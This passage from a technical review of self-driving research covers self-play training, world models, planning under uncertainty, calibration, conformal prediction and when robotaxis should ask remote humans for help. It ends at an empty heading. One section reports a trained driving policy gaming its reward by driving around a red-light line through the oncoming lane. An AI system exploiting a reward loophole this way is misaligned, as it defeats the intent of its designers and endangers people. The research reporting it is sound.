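where λ sets the weight of imitation. Where the recordings contain many similar scenes, the policy learns mostly from the human drivers, and where they contain few, it learns mostly from the reward. The reward was simple. It penalised the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or of the road's edge, and had no term for progress.

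They had more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A separate model picked out the hardest segments by predicting where a Waymo planner would have a collision or a near miss. These are the results after training on the hardest tenth:

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
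| Open-loop imitation | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

The combination cut failures (collisions or departures from the road) in the hardest scenes by 38% compared with the better kind of imitation, but made no clear difference across all scenes. It also drove about a tenth less distance, so some of the gain may have come from driving more timidly. A small reward for progress recovered much of the distance with little loss of safety, but a large one made the driving worse.

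All the other road users repeated their recorded movements. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures of the combined method and found that 15 were collisions in which a replayed road user ran into the car, which was no longer where the human driver had been. Closed-loop imitation, which stays closer to the recording, had only 6 such collisions in 40 failures. Replay therefore penalises a car for departing from the recording, even when a real driver would have braked to avoid hitting it.

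### Self-play

In self-play, every vehicle in the simulator runs a copy of the policy being trained, so the other traffic reacts to the car and improves along with it. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple used this method on a scale that nobody had tried before. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, ran 1.6 billion kilometres of driving in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors, and the policy trained without any human driving data.

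Each simulated road user received different reward weights. Some drove cautiously, others were likely to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. The policy could not see the others' weights or destinations, so it had to cope with all these kinds of behavior. The reward included a small penalty for each moment that passed, except while a car was stationary, so waiting was not penalized. The researchers also kept red lights to ten seconds or less, because with longer ones the discount on future rewards could make running the light worthwhile.

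The policy beat the best specialised systems on three outside tests: CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings. On Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged that it could have avoided only five. In traffic made up of careful copies of itself, it drove more than 3 million kilometres between incidents.

Some tests resemble the situations that stop robotaxis. In one, an accident blocked all but one lane of a highway. Early in training, the cars crashed. Later, those in the farthest lane got stuck. After about 90 million kilometres, all of them merged reliably in 100 trials. In another test, closures forced three streams of traffic into one with no traffic lights, and the cars needed the full 1.6 billion kilometres of training to master it. A car driven by the policy also took another route when something blocked the road 156 metres ahead,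 and overtook a vehicle that stopped in front of it. No traffic lights worked in a fifth of the training runs, so the cars had a lot of practice at junctions where the lights were out. But they practised with one another, and the reward contained no rule about who should go first.

Sisask and colleagues tried a similar approach with much smaller models and far less simulated driving. On one set of CARLA routes, the model that was better at finishing routes scored 29 out of 100, compared with 93 for GIGAFLOW. In some of the failures, the car pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was coming the other way, and both braked in time but then stayed stopped. A car trained with copies of itself may learn to rely on the other driver to make room, which CARLA's scripted traffic didn't do.

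The policy also exploited a flaw in its reward. The simulator drew each red light as a line across the lanes entering a junction, so the car could avoid the penalty by driving around the line in the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers watched. GIGAFLOW's reward appears to have worked similarly, yet its policy rarely ran red lights, so a policy doesn't always exploit a loophole in its reward.

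The policy did learn some other traffic rules. It turned from the correct lane in all but one of 128 scenes, and gave way to pedestrians on a crosswalk in 85% of cases, usually by driving behind them. But give-way lines had hardly any effect, and hiding them from the policy changed the outcome in only one of 63 scenes where a car on a side road met one on the main road. In those scenes, the car with priority gave way 59% of the time. The cars avoided collisions because they had found their own way of sharing a junction, but human drivers on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

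A small amount of human driving can correct some of this. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first trained a simple model to copy human drivers. They then ran self-play with a penalty for straying from that model's choices. The reward was just +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They tested the policies among replayed human traffic in 10,000 new scenes:

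| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with human data | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with human data | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Cars trained purely by self-play tended to squeeze through narrow gaps, while those trained with some human data waited for others to pass. The cars trained with human data collided less but left the road more often, which the reward penalizes as much as a collision, so total failures fell by less than collisions did.

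Newer simulators are designed to make the other road users more varied. *TerraZero* (2026) criticises GIGAFLOW for using only artificial maps and giving every road user the same kind of motion. *SHRED* (2026) gives pedestrians and cyclists their own ways of moving and rewards. Simulating a flagger would require a further change, because everyone in GIGAFLOW earns rewards for getting somewhere and so has no reason to stand in the road and direct traffic.

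### Adding cameras and generated scenes

A policy that receives a list of objects can't drive a car that has only sensor data. One solution is to have it teach a model that uses cameras. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) does this with DAgger, a method in which an expert labels the situations the learner gets into. The expert is a GIGAFLOW policy, so it can label as many situations as needed. On HUGSIM, a closed-loop test with realistic images, the resulting model scored 14.6 points higher than one trained by plain imitation. In one example, the new model slows down behind a braking vehicle and drives around it once the vehicle stops, whereas the imitation model fails. Driving around the vehicle is counted as correct here, but it would be wrong if the vehicle had joined a queue.

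*CLEAR* (2026) applies closed-loop reinforcement learning to vision-language-action models, which can reason in text. The model first learns basic driving by imitation, then improves by trial and error in the simulator.

Such training needs images of places where the car never drove. A world model is a generative model that produces these images by predicting what the sensors would show after each action. Waymo (2026) described one built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a large collection of videos. Waymo's model generates camera images and lidar data. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, move other road users, alter the traffic lights, or have the car take a different route from the recorded one. Waymo's examples include a broken-down truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road, and a car that has to get around a vehicle stopped in its lane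 on a freeway.

On the road, a company sees only the outcome of the choice its car made, but in simulation it can also test the alternatives. Waymo can rerun a real scene in which its car yielded and check whether it could safely have driven on. A company could test requests for human help the same way. If the car goes ahead in the rerun and nothing goes wrong, the request was probably needless.

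The answer depends on how accurately the world model fills in what was out of sight. If a truck hid the road ahead in the recording, the model has to generate that part of the scene. It could produce a realistic empty road in one run and a realistic queue in the next. Running the scene many times would measure how often the model generates a queue, which may differ from how often there is one in reality. Waymo gives no figures for how closely its generated scenes match later events on real roads.

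*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) uses a world model for training as well as testing. The researchers built interactive scenes from NavSim, a public driving dataset, and used them to train an existing end-to-end policy further with reinforcement learning. The policy then collided less often and completed more scenes, and in one comparison it handled parked vehicles in its path. The test scenes came from separate recordings but were made the same way. The policy may therefore have improved partly by learning how vehicles behave in that world model, so a test in another simulator would be more convincing.

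### Planning for more than one interpretation

A trained policy reacts in the way its reward taught it. A planner can instead work out the consequences of each interpretation while the car is driving. The usual framework is the partially observable Markov decision process introduced earlier, in which the car acts on a belief b about the state of the world. *Improving Automated Driving through POMDP Planning with Human Internal States* (2020) defines the aim as finding a policy that maps each belief to the action with the highest expected sum of future rewards. After taking action a and observing o, the car updates its belief in each new state s′:

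b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′, a) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Here T is the chance that action a leads from state s to state s′, and Z is the chance of observing o in the new state. The sum runs over all the old states s, and the car rescales the results so that they add up to 1. *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a cycle in which the car plans from its current belief, takes only the first action, observes, updates the belief and plans again.

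An exact search soon becomes impossible because the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of steps, as *Efficient Uncertainty-aware Decision-making for Automated Driving Using Guided Branching* (2020) explains. *Vec-QMDP* (2026) limits the search to nine possible manoeuvres, each lasting two seconds, over a horizon of eight seconds. Even so, ten possible observations after each manoeuvre would produce 90⁴ branches, or about 66 million. The planner therefore uses an approximation called QMDP, which scores each manoeuvre as if the car would know the true state immediately afterwards. This is fast, but it gives the car no reason to creep forward for a better view, because it assumes the car will learn the true state whichever manoeuvre it chooses.

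Contingency planning is a simpler method. *RACP* (2024) prepares a separate plan for each thing that the other road users may intend, but requires all the plans to begin in the same way. The objective is to minimise

J_shared + Σ p(λ) × J_λ

J_shared is the cost of the common first part, p(λ) is the probability of interpretation λ, and J_λ is the cost of the plan that follows if λ turns out to be true. The first part must be safe under every interpretation. *CoPlanner* (2025) replaces the average with a more general measure of risk, which could give extra weight to the worst outcome.

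The branching time is when the plans separate. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) describes how to postpone it for as long as the car can still carry out every plan. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the truck is 50 metres ahead. It can brake comfortably at 2 metres per second squared and should stop five metres short. If it holds its speed, it has to choose between steering out and stopping after two seconds. If it starts braking gently at once, it has almost five seconds before it is 15 metres from the truck, where both are still possible. Slowing down early more than doubles the time it has to observe the truck, and is right whether the truck is queueing or parked.

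The same paper notes that this kind of planner assumes the uncertainty is gone by the branching time. That assumption can be dangerous. Suppose the chance of a queue is 20%, and edging out for a look costs 1 and reveals nine queues out of ten. With the costs from the earlier example, the options compare as follows:

| Plan | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Pass at once | 2,000 |
| Wait behind the truck | 160 |
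| Look once, and pass if no queue is visible | 201 |
| Ask at once | 15 |
| Look once, and ask if no queue is visible | 13 |
| Look up to three times, and pass if no queue is visible | 5 |

If the car sees no queue, the chance of one falls to 2.4%. That is still far above the threshold for asking, so a planner that keeps track of this probability would ask. A planner that assumes there is no queue would pass, and would do worse on average than one that never looked for a queue.

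If each look is an independent test, three looks appear to be best, since they bring the chance of a queue down to 0.025%. But if the truck hides the same stretch of road every time, the second and third looks add no information, and a car that counts them as new evidence will become overconfident. The planner's model of its own sensors therefore matters as much as the search. *Resolving Multiple-Dynamic Model Uncertainty in Hypothesis-Driven Belief-MDPs* (2024) studies the same tradeoff with a drone that must either continue an inspection or find out which of several hypotheses about its situation is true.

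A policy can also learn to respond to what other road users do without explicit search. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested their policy in pairs of scenes that differed only in how one nearby vehicle behaved, and it chose a suitable manoeuvre in each. However, its input covers only the current moment, so it can't distinguish a truck that stopped ten seconds ago from one that has been there for nine minutes. In the truck example, the length of the stop is the main evidence.

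### From the simulator to the road

Simulation is most useful for comparing two versions of a driving policy. Developers can test both on the same thousand stopped trucks with the same oncoming traffic. The simulator records whether each truck was really parked, so it can count overconfident errors that would go unnoticed on a real street. Absolute figures, such as GIGAFLOW's 3 million kilometres between incidents, are much less reliable because the simulation leaves out much of what makes a scene ambiguous.

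GIGAFLOW adds some noise and shows each car only its 20 nearest neighbours during training, but it does not explicitly model objects that hide other objects. A car behind a stopped truck can therefore see the vehicles in front of the truck, and can usually tell whether the truck is waiting in a queue or making a delivery. Its success at passing stopped vehicles is weak evidence of how it would do when the truck blocks its view. Sisask and colleagues also gave their policy perfect knowledge of everything nearby, and write that it needs training with hidden objects and detection errors before it can drive in Tartu.

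The simulated people are another weakness. Replayed drivers don't react to the car, scripted ones follow simple rules, and copies of the policy share its habits. *SPACeR* (2025) describes the difference between self-play policies and human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using those policies on real roads. This difference probably matters most at road works, where a driver may wave the car through, or a police officer may signal something that contradicts the traffic light. If a developer scripts a flagger who always holds up a clear sign, the test shows only that the car can follow clear signs.

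Small differences in how simulators work can also have large effects. The first policies that Sisask and colleagues trained made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. Adding random variation to the steering and acceleration during training solved the problem. Most of the red-light violations the researchers watched arose because their own simulator penalised a car for touching the line on red, while CARLA also penalised one that had crossed the line but not yet fully entered the junction.

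Tests on real vehicles are still rare. According to *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), most policies trained in simulators depend on inputs a real car doesn't have and on how the simulated car responds to its controls. The project translated both and deployed a CARLA-trained policy on a full-size vehicle without further training on the road. This shows that transfer is possible, but handling an ambiguous scene also depends on what the policy learned about other people.

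A sensible fix in the simulator can still teach a policy something false about real traffic. Limiting red lights to ten seconds stopped GIGAFLOW's cars from becoming impatient, and the policy handled longer lights in outside tests, perhaps because it has no memory. A policy with memory might learn that a truck that has not moved for 30 seconds is never waiting at a light. Developers could look for such errors by comparing the simulator with their own driving logs. If queueing trucks take a median of 40 seconds to move off in the logs but only eight in the simulator, a car trained in the simulator will stop waiting in real queues too soon.

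## Tests of whether a car can tell when it is likely to be wrong

On a real street, a car can use only its own estimate of its chance of error to decide when to ask for help. Researchers test whether these estimates are right on average, and whether they are higher in scenes where the car makes mistakes.

### Calibration and ranking

*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) gives the usual definition of calibration: when a well-calibrated model states a confidence of 95%, it is right about 95% of the time. To measure departures from this, researchers sort a model's answers into groups with similar stated confidence. The expected calibration error is

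Σ (n_b/N) × |average confidence in group b − share correct in group b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Suppose a model states 90% for 100 answers and gets 80 right, then states 60% for another 100 and gets 60 right. Its calibration error is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 percentage points.

A small calibration error can lead a car to make the wrong decision. If the car estimates a risk of 0.1% in scenes where the true risk is 0.3%, its calibration error is only 0.2 percentage points, which would be an excellent score in any of the tests below. But with the earlier threshold of 0.15%, the car would go ahead in all of those scenes when it should ask.

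The risk-coverage curve measures how well a system's confidence scores rank cases by their likelihood of error. It plots the error rate on the cases the system handles itself against coverage, the share of cases that it handles. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) draws the curve by moving the confidence threshold from 0 to 1. A smaller area under the curve means better performance.

As an invented example, suppose a car would make 20 errors in 1,000 scenes if it never asked. It asks about the scenes it is least certain of, and the answers are always right:

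| Share of scenes it asks about | Errors left, good ranking | Error rate on the rest | Errors left, poor ranking | Error rate on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 2.0% | 20 | 2.0% |
| 5% | 3 | 0.3% | 19 | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2 | 0.2% | 18 | 2.0% |
| 20% | 1 | 0.1% | 16 | 2.0% |

With good ranking, asking about the least certain 5% of 1,000 situations removes 17 of the 20 errors, and 33 of the 50 requests are needless. With poor ranking, 50 requests remove one error and 49 are needless. The error rate among the remaining situations stays flat at 2% with poor ranking, while with good ranking it drops steeply and then levels off. It levels off because the car is confident about the few errors that remain, so doubling the requests from 50 to 100 removes only one more error.

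As noted earlier, a car can be perfectly calibrated and still rank scenes badly. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, found that calibration and ranking do come apart in practice. They gave five fairly small models 1,000 questions from French driving theory tests. The ranking score is the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a right one, so 50% is no better than a coin toss:

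| Model | Correct answers | Calibration error (points) | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveFusionQA | 50.4% | 13.5 | 49.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 55.2% | 19.5 | 55.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 55.8% | 21.5 | 53.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 53.8% | 21.9 | 51.3% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 45.5% | 24.0 | 56.6% |

Of the five models, the best-calibrated was the worst at ranking its answers by how likely they were to be wrong, and the worst-calibrated was the best at it. This mismatch may be partly due to the method, because the ranking score used a separate uncertainty measure that also accounts for how much the image contributed to the answer. None of the models ranked its answers well enough to make an asking threshold very useful.

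In another of their tests, which used street scenes from Boston and Singapore, artificial glare cut Qwen3.5's share of correct answers from 42.1% to 29.5% and raised its calibration error from 49.5 to 63.4 points. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 92% without glare and 93% with it.

### Ensembles and their disagreement

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task. They learn to make similar predictions for situations with plentiful training data, but their predictions differ in unfamiliar scenes, so disagreement can be a sign that the car is likely to be wrong.

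Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, built a planner on this idea and called it robust imitative planning. Each network learns from a different random sample of expert driving and scores a plan by the logarithm of the probability that an expert would drive it. The variance of those scores measures the disagreement. For example, three networks might score two plans for the stopped truck like this:

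| Plan | Network A | Network B | Network C | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | −1 | −2 | −9 | −4.0 | −9 |
| Wait | −3 | −3 | −4 | −3.3 | −4 |

With network A alone, the car would pass. The most cautious version of the planner chooses the plan with the highest minimum score, so it waits. Another version uses the average score and also waits here. The variance of the scores is about 12.7 for passing and 0.2 for waiting.

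Filos and colleagues trained their planners in one simulated town and tested them on road layouts it did not contain. The cautious version, which used an ensemble of networks, completed 87% of drives with unusual turns, compared with 74% for a planner with a single network. On hills the figures were 88% and 70%, and at roundabouts 42% and 20%. For each method, the researchers also collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and examined the uncertainty four seconds earlier. Disagreement among the ensemble's networks gave a useful warning of the crash, while the single network's score for its own plan did not.

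An adaptive version of the planner requests an action from an expert when its networks disagree by more than a set threshold, then uses the response to update the networks. Filos and colleagues used separate data to set the threshold for a chosen rate of missed warnings. As the planner collected more responses, it succeeded more often on the tasks it had handled worst. The expert was the simulator's autopilot, which does not tire or misread a scene. The researchers also warn that a model that keeps learning this way can forget what it learned before.

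Disagreement between networks measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little training data and shrinks as more is added. It does not measure aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the scene itself. Even after training on a million recordings of stopped trucks, every network might give a 50% chance that a particular truck is queueing. The networks would agree, but the car still wouldn't know whether to pass. A car therefore needs both the probability and a measure of how much the networks disagree about it.

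Running several large models at once takes several times the computing power of running one. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) proposes a method for robots that uses less computing power by measuring the disagreement among slightly altered copies of one trained model. In *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Wintel, Høeg and colleagues generated 128 candidate paths from each camera and lidar frame. A simple safety rule based on those paths raised the driving score in a simulated test by 1.7%. A wide spread of paths can show that a scene allows several actions, but a model that has learned the wrong thing may produce 128 similar wrong paths.

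### Detectors of unfamiliar input

A more direct approach is to check whether the scene resembles the training data. A detector can do this by comparing the model's internal summary of the scene with summaries of familiar ones. *Fail2Drive* (2026) tested seven driving systems in simulation and found that they failed to adapt to even small changes in familiar scenarios, which shows why developers want such a warning.

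But unfamiliar scenes are not always difficult. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) studied robots that follow written instructions and found that detecting unfamiliar input was easier than predicting failure. On the same kind of ranking score as before, the detector for unfamiliar input reached 95%. The failure predictor reached 85%, and only after the robot had carried out 60 actions. Without information about the task's progress, it reached 79%. A car that asked about everything unfamiliar would make needless requests about every new design of traffic cone, yet make none when behind an ordinary delivery truck, which is familiar but ambiguous. Signs of trouble during the manoeuvre may come too late if the car is already in the oncoming lane.

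### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's confidence into a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a guaranteed rate. The best-known example in robotics is KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) described in *Robots That Ask For Help*. It works as follows:

1. A language model proposes four possible next actions, the researchers add "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability.
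2. The researchers collect N scenes in which they know the right action, 400 in their experiments. Each scene's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right action.
3. They choose an acceptable failure rate ε, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as the cut-off q.
4. In a new scene, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If exactly one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

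With 99 scenes and an ε of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th-lowest score. If that score is 0.7, the car keeps every option with a probability of at least 30%. If it gave passing the truck a probability of 55% and waiting 40%, it would keep both options and ask for help. If it gave passing 85% and waiting 10%, it would pass.

The guarantee assumes that the new scene is exchangeable with the 99 others, meaning that shuffling it in among them would make no statistical difference. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the cut-off, in which case the right action is in the set. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

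In one experiment, a robot using a method called KnowNo picked up and sorted objects in an office kitchen after ambiguous instructions. It chose a correct plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. A simpler method that added up the model's uncorrected probabilities was equally accurate but asked for help in 81% of trials. When the researchers replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, KnowNo still met its guaranteed success rate of 85%, but it asked for help in 86% of trials because a weaker model needs more help to reach the same rate.

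KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the text given to the language model describes the scene correctly and that the person always answers faithfully. A car can't rely on either assumption, and its acceptable failure rate is about a hundred times lower than KnowNo's. For a failure rate (ε) of 0.0015, the formula for the cut-off needs at least 666 scenes with known answers. With fewer, no finite cut-off is high enough, so the car would keep every option and always ask for help.

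The guarantee is also an average over all scenes. If road works made up 1% of scenes, a car could go wrong in 15% of them and still meet an overall rate of 0.15%, provided it made no errors elsewhere. Developers cannot guarantee the rate for each scene from finite data without further assumptions.

Distribution shift undermines the guarantee more directly, because scenes recorded last year are not exchangeable with a street that a city dug up this morning. Developers can try to allow for the shift by keeping more options, but *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) points out that a guarantee is of limited use once the predictions become too wide to inform a decision. A car with predictions that wide would ask for help in nearly every unfamiliar scene.

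### Checkers that watch the planner

A separate program can check each planned path before the car drives it. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) drew the planned path on the front camera image and had a general vision-language model judge whether the path was safe. They then calibrated the judgement with conformal prediction. Because collisions are rare, they set separate cut-offs for safe and unsafe paths. They also gave more weight to past scenes that resembled the current one.

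They tested the checker on 15,321 frames from simulated scenarios that it had not seen, including sudden braking, pedestrians on the road and a wall across it. The aim was to flag 90% of the paths that would cause a collision within 2.5 seconds:

| Checker | Collision paths flagged | Safe paths flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, uncalibrated | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen, calibrated | 89.6% | 51.8% |
| Cosmos, uncalibrated | 39.1% | 1.9% |
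| Cosmos, calibrated | 88.4% | 44.5% |

Calibration nearly achieved the target, although Marques and colleagues acknowledge that their frames may not be exchangeable. It did so largely by flagging about half of all safe paths as dangerous. In the test, about one frame in six led to a collision, so the calibrated Qwen checker gave three false alarms for every correct one. If one path in 10,000 led to a collision, it would give nearly 6,000 false alarms for every correct one.

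No company could send that many requests to remote assistants. An alarm could still prompt a simpler response, such as easing off the accelerator. In 38% of frames, the Qwen checker kept both "safe" and "unsafe" as possible answers, and the researchers suggest that the car could respond differently to these frames than to a clear warning.

### Asking the model how sure it is

Many newer driving models can write text, so a developer could ask them how confident they are. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) found that this gave almost no useful information. The average stated confidence of Qwen2-VL, a small general model, stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 image conditions. In very low light, only 22% of its answers were right, but its average stated confidence was still 0.87. The model's internal probabilities were much more informative, with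 ranking scores of 82% to 99%.

Asking the model to reason before stating its confidence may not help much. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of a model's written reasoning and compared the confidence it then stated. The model's confidence in what it had seen barely changed in 64–73% of cases. After training meant to improve calibration, that share rose to 70–79%, so the stated confidence depended even less on the reasoning.

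Developers can instead estimate confidence by combining the probabilities that a model gives to the tokens it writes, a baseline that *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* tested on robots. They can also train the model to choose "I don't know" as an answer. *GLiDE* (2026) distinguishes this from a threshold that another program applies afterwards, and suggests using both. A company can change the threshold without retraining the model, for example when its assistants are busy, whereas a model trained to answer "I don't know" will do so about as often as its training examples taught it to.

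### Learning when help is useful

The methods above estimate whether a machine will fail, but asking a person for help is worthwhile only if the person would do better. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) addresses both questions, though it studies human-robot teams exploring difficult terrain, not cars on public roads.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a policy for when the robot should ask for human help. They trained it on records of 134 simulated missions and on data from a model of how novices and experts intervene. The policy's inputs are the robot's recent movements, its progress and a map of nearby obstacles. The policy also learns to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and with human help. It earns a reward when help leads to progress, and a penalty when it asks, nobody answers, and the robot starts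 moving again anyway.

Twenty people then supervised a four-legged Spot robot outdoors while also checking its labels for objects. Each person did three ten-minute sessions, one without alerts, one with alerts from fixed rules, such as having barely moved for 12 seconds, and one with the learned policy:

| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
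| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The policy requested help mostly when it predicted little progress without it, and more often when it predicted that help would work. This means it learned something about how h, defined earlier, varies from scene to scene.

A robotaxi company has the records to try something similar but would need a different reward. Jiang and colleagues rewarded the robot for covering ground, so their policy learned to ask for help when the robot was stuck. A car that pulls out past a queue is making progress, so this reward would give a policy no incentive to interrupt it. The method is therefore better suited to reducing needless requests for help than to catching overconfident errors.

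### Models in work zones

Asking about a few doubtful scenes can work only if the model is right in most of the others. In *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning*, Liao, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that general and driving-specific vision-language models failed to plan a correct path in 68% of cases from the ROADWork dataset. At that rate, even a perfect ranking of scenes by likelihood of error would help little. If a car asked about 50 scenes out of 1,000 and would have been wrong in all 50, it would still be wrong in 630 of the other 950, or 66%.

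The true rate of dangerous plans is probably lower, because the researchers counted a plan as a failure if it was too far from the recorded path in the image, and some safe plans will have been that far away. Newer models may also do better. Liao and colleagues cut the average path error to about a third of its previous level by having the system look up similar past failures and apply corrections written for them, but they didn't measure whether the models were less confident when they failed.

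*WZPlanner* (Sahu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer example of misplaced confidence. Its model, trained in two simulated towns, detects lane edges and work-zone boundaries. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, is high only if it finds most of the boundaries and raises few false alarms. For lanes, F1 fell from 0.97 in the training towns to 0.50 in new ones. For work zones in the hardest new town, it was 0.08.

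The model had detected many of those work zones, but with scores below the cut-off of 0.30. That cut-off had worked in familiar towns, but it discarded these detections before the planner could use them. Lowering it to 0.03 raised F1 to 0.36 without any change to the model.

### Errors that raise no uncertainty

The hardest failures to catch are those in which the model misses a cone or sign entirely. Suppose a car fails to detect the cones that close its lane. Its planner's input shows an empty lane, so it estimates the risk of continuing at 0.05%, as it does on thousands of ordinary streets. Lowering the asking threshold enough to catch this scene would make the car ask on all of those streets too. These errors lie on the flat part of the risk-coverage curve. Missed closures of this kind have led to robotaxi recalls, which a later section covers.

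An ensemble doesn't necessarily help, because networks trained on the same recordings can all miss the same cone. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) showed in *ReactBench-AD* that current driving models may respond little even to obvious hazards. They inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car into real driving scenes, at the point the vehicle would reach half a second to two seconds later, and compared each model's plan with its plan for the original scene.

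All six models reacted weakly. In 35% of scenes where a pedestrian walked into the car's way, AutoVLA's path changed by less than five centimetres on average. The best result came from Alpamayo 1.5 when a pedestrian was standing two seconds ahead, but 62% of its plans were still unsafe. An ordinary detector found the objects in 99.3% of the front camera images, so they were not hard to see.

The two Alpamayo models usually wrote that the car should slow down or stop for the pedestrian, but most of their planned paths did not slow the car enough. With the inserted car, their explanations were often also wrong. Alpamayo 1.5 described it as stationary in only 33% of cases and Alpamayo 2 in 24%, perhaps because vehicles ahead were usually moving in their training data. A model that mistakes a stopped truck for a moving one will not assess whether the truck is parked or queueing.

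The study tested single plans, so it cannot show whether the models would have braked harder a moment later. It also did not measure the models' uncertainty. But if a hazard barely changes the plan, an uncertainty measure based on the plans may barely change either.

An alternative to detecting errors is to train the model not to make them. Theodoridis and colleagues briefly trained one model, ReCogDrive, to brake for inserted objects, and included examples in which the objects were safely off its path. Before this training, seeing the object raised the share of safe plans by 0.5 percentage points. Afterwards, it raised the share by 41.4 points, and by 28.1 points for animals, which were not in the training data. The model's score on ordinary driving hardly fell. This is promising for emergency braking, but a closed lane may require a lane change or a detour, which is harder to teach with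 one simple rule.

Another is to add a sensor or detector that does not depend on the driving model. The 99.3% result suggests that a simple check of the planned path against detected people and cars would catch many of these failures. Cones are harder, and the general detectors that Ghosh and colleagues tested found few road-work objects. Sahu and colleagues gave their car a separate lidar that limits its speed according to the distance d to anything solid in its path:

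maximum speed = √(2 × 2 × (d − 3))

in metres and seconds. At 10 metres, the limit is about 5 metres per second, whether or not the car has recognised the object. On 228 simulated routes, their car with a camera-based model had 47 collisions, compared with 71 for SimLingo, an earlier model. But SimLingo used its own speed control, so the test doesn't show how many collisions the lidar prevented. Such a system would also not react to wet concrete, a flagger at the roadside or a wide gap between two cones.

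The benefit of a second sensor depends on whether it fails in different scenes from the first. If a camera misses one closure in 100, a lidar misses one in 20, and their failures are independent, both will miss the same closure about once in 2,000. But if half of the camera's misses happen because a van hides the cones, the lidar will miss those closures too, and both will fail in about one closure in 190. It is difficult to measure on the road how often both sensors fail together. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) updates the confidence in a cone detector as the car drives, but it uses a simulator that supplies the true position of every cone.

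A closure map doesn't depend on the car's sensors. If the map shows a closure where the cameras show an open lane, the conflict is a reason to slow down or ask. But Sahu and colleagues note that the maps in a car may not show closures. Suppose notices cover 70% of closures and the cameras miss 1%. If these two kinds of miss were independent, the car would have no warning of 0.3% of closures. The real figure is probably higher, because an emergency repair is likely to have fewer cones and no notice.

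The car can also slow down on evidence that is too weak to justify a request. On the earlier scale, six seconds of delay counts as 1 and driving into a closed lane counts as 10,000. If slowing down added six seconds but gave the car enough time to notice most closures, reducing the expected harm from a closure to 1,000, it would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a closure was above about 0.011%. That is less than a tenth of the asking threshold. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) takes a related approach, tracking a work zone as the car approaches, enters and leaves it, and using this to regulate speed.

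Sahu and colleagues' results suggest that weak evidence is often available, but an F1 of 0.36 means many misses or false alarms. A car that kept slowing for no reason would irritate passengers and might be hit from behind, so it has to slow gently. Slowing on weak evidence also requires at least a faint response from the detector. Without one, the warning has to come from another sensor or a map.

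## Studies of the people who give remote help

Asking for help makes a car safer only if the answer is more reliable than the car's own choice. The earlier cost examples assumed that a car still goes wrong one time in a thousand after getting help, but that figure was invented. Experiments on remote operators show how quickly they answer, how hard they find the work and which controls they prefer, but rarely how often their answers are right.

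### From one fact to the steering wheel

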